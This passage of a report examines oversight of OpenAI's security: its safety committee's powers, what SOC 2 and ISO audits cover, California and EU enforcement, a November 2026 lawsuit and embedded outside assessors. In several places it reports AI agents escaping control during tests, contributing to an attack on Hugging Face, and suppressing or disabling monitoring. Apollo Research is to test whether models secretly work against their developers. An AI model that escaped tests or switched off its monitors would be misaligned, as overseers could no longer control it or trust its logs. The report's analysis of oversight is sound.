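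The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes. OpenAI published the results in September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). It listed five recommendations and said it was adopting them all: independent governance, stronger security, more openness about safety work, more collaboration with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models.

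One part of the security recommendation was "expanded internal information segmentation", which OpenAI said it was pursuing. This means limiting staff access to information they don't need. The Financial Times' later report on information tenting is some evidence that this happened. But OpenAI had tented its Strawberry project before the committee reported, so the recommendation may only have endorsed a change already under way.

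OpenAI also said it was adding staff to its security operations teams, which already worked around the clock. Larger shifts can look at alerts sooner, but they would not have solved the main problem of July 2026, which was that the staff who repaired the crashed service didn't know what colleagues had seen in May.

OpenAI said only that it was "carefully evaluating" an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which would collect reports of attacks from its members and pass on warnings, as such centres already do for banks and power companies. If a hacker sent the same fake login page to three AI laboratories, a report from the first could let the other two block it before anyone typed in a password. OpenAI later described sharing details of one phishing campaign directly with other laboratories, which achieves some of the same benefit without a new organisation.

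OpenAI gave no figures or dates for any of this. It published only a summary of what it was adopting, and the public doesn't know what weaknesses the committee found during its 90-day review.

### What the committee may do

The review also changed the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman and the other employees left the committee. Morris (2024) explained in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

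Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework describes a more limited role. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from OpenAI's leadership, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board. The leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. This appears to conflict with the September 2024 announcement, in which OpenAI said the committee would approve its new integrated framework, unless OpenAI meant some other document.

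In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan and secured conditions before agreeing not to object. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several about the committee:

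- It stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices across the whole business.
- It can require protective measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

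The California Attorney General (2025) obtained similar terms in a signed memorandum, which goes further by requiring the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right matters more for theft than the power to halt a release, because a thief can copy a model long before its launch. The committee could use it to reject a weak rule for access to checkpoints, which it could not correct by holding back a release.

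It is unclear whether the approval right reaches that far. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that his committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". But OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security action, or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 setting out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant contract language.

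### How well the committee can check

The same campaign quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee uses its powers, since he was testifying in court. It isn't known which models he meant or whether security was ever the reason.

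The committee's weakness is that its members are part-time directors who mostly see what managers bring them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. OpenAI's handling of its runaway agents shows the risk. By 27 June 2026 the company's responders had linked suspicious activity to a cyber test, and they advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this before the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident.

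The committee could see more if it asked. California's memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore probably ask for the access logs for the stored weights, or have testers try to steal a model from an ordinary researcher's account. There is no public sign that it has done either.

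The committee gained technical expertise in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed a former head of OpenAI's alignment research to the committee and to the foundation's board. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to satisfy another of the conditions, that a second director besides Kolter should sit only on the nonprofit's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stays out of matters involving OpenAI. His specialty is how models behave, so Nakasone's experience is probably still more relevant to protecting files.

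The committee does not appear to have published any report on security. The restructuring terms require the company to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, but that report doesn't have to cover security or the committee's work. The first was due around the end of October 2026.

The company must also let California's attorney general meet senior managers every quarter. The state can use these meetings to ask questions, but the answers come from management. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

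### What a certificate covers

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification help validate its security controls.

In a SOC 2 report, a company describes one of its systems and the controls that protect it. An accounting firm checks those controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are required, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality. In a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls at one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

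The auditor tests samples. If OpenAI listed multi-party approval for access to weight storage as a control, the auditor might select 25 grants of access and ask for the record of each approval. If 2% of all grants had been made without approval, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The auditor would be much more likely to notice a rule that staff routinely ignored. An employee who used a flaw to get around the system would leave no grant to sample.

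ISO 27001 mainly covers how a company manages security. The auditor checks whether the company has identified its security risks, chosen controls for them, made somebody responsible for each, and corrected what went wrong. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A company can accept a risk and still be certified if it followed the process properly, so the certificate does not show that any given control is strong.

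The company sets the scope in both cases, so it can submit only the service that business customers use. This is a legitimate choice, since customers pay for assurance about the systems that hold their data.

OpenAI doesn't say in the framework which systems it submitted for audit. It says its security programme protects model weights and that the audits support the programme, but this doesn't establish that an auditor has examined the research clusters. The other standards it lists seem to relate to customer services. ISO 27017 covers cloud services, and 27018 and 27701 concern personal data. So it remains unknown whether any certificate covers the research environment.

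Even an audit report that covered the clusters might leave out the companies that host them, because auditors commonly exclude a cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. A reader would need a report from each of OpenAI's hosts to learn who can open a server cabinet there.

Companies usually show the full SOC 2 report to business customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The report must describe the system the auditor tested, so those customers could quickly check the audit's scope. They can't publish what they read, but OpenAI could publish the scope in one sentence without helping attackers.

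### California's frontier AI law

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework.

The Act requires a company to describe its security but sets no minimum standard for it, so a company with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately. A company breaks the law if it promises to require two approvals and sometimes accepts only one. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how well a company follows its framework.

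State officials mostly see documents that companies submit or publish. Large developers send them summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Companies may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or security if they keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't provide for inspections of research clusters. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

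Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and far less for OpenAI. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Some critics have claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

California's first big case against OpenAI over its agents rests, as far as press accounts show, on older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance, which means harm to rights that a community shares, and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices,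 and its ban on unlawful ones can let the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and it took an official with legal powers to learn about the rest.

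OpenAI might have described several related incidents as one in its public reports, or given investigators minor cases that it considered too trivial to publish, either of which would complicate the comparison. The complaint is also one side's account. But this is the only known comparison of OpenAI's public disclosures on this subject with its internal records.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, so he has a point about fairness, but his statement doesn't address the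 gap between 80 and 27.

Bonta also noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Logs are poor evidence of security if the programs they record can interfere with them. RAND's SL4 uses hardware to prevent anyone from editing logs, which would help, but any activity the monitor never recorded would still be missing.

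The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count violations by other measures, such as how many people a misleading statement reached, which could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order.

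The case concerns agents that escaped from tests run on OpenAI's research infrastructure, and theft of weights is at most a side issue. If the case gets far enough, the state could question engineers under oath, demand internal records and perhaps have experts examine the systems. No other public body has come as close to seeing the controls. Much of what the state learns could stay under seal, and a settlement would end the process early.

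### The European Commission and later audit duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information, including about security practices, and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. It can also run its own tests on a model, demand changes and restrict the model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for OpenAI is far more than California's Act allows.

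OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU's Code of Practice, and the subsidiary's board oversees the related risks for EU purposes. OpenAI has promised to draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem if a yearly review finds that it isn't following the Code.

A Commission official could ask for the fuller version of OpenAI's framework, its register of every place that stores weights and the name of the attackers it plans to stop, but all of this would still be OpenAI's own account. Testing a model shows what it can do but gives little information about who can copy it. The Commission must also generally keep business secrets confidential, so its questions could improve OpenAI's security without informing the public. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for four months and, as far as is publicly known, had neither fined OpenAI nor published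 findings about its security.

Illinois plans to go further than California by requiring outside audits, but that requirement begins later. How much the audits help weight security will depend on what the auditors examine. They could find any contradictions between OpenAI's internal policies and its published framework by comparing the documents, but they would need the storage logs to find an account that read the weights without approval.

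### Assessors inside OpenAI

Two voluntary commitments made in September 2026 were meant to give outsiders a closer look at AI companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside his company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and has no legal force.

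OpenAI took its first concrete step on 16 November, the day California sued. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations whose researchers would work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
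- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge a model's alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

OpenAI says the assessors may use some of the same resources as its researchers, including checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. This is much more access than METR and Redwood Research had when they spent six days in OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. The arrangement also gives staff an approved way to talk to outside evaluators, weeks after OpenAI dismissed three researchers over its handling of sensitive information.

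METR and Apollo will be able to test one control, the monitoring that should catch a model trying to break out or steal data. But all four organisations study how models behave, and none of their announced tasks covers who can read the weights, how approvers decide, or whether an employee could get a file past the network rules. An assessor might notice a careless rule while working there, but nobody has asked the assessors to look for one.

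The scheme also adds people with access to valuable material. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the assessors can read the checkpoint files or only query the models. If they can read the files, each assessor has an account that a hacker could steal and is one more person whom a foreign government could pressure. OpenAI's protocols include a secure environment on its own premises, which reduces the risk of leaks from a small organisation's laptops. They also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication, which matter because OpenAI chooses the assessors and controls their access.

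OpenAI announced the scheme before the assessors had reported. It linked the work to its promise of independent assessments under the White House accord and said it would work with more third parties. If OpenAI wanted outsiders to check its claims about weights, the obvious addition would be a firm that specialises in breaking into networks.
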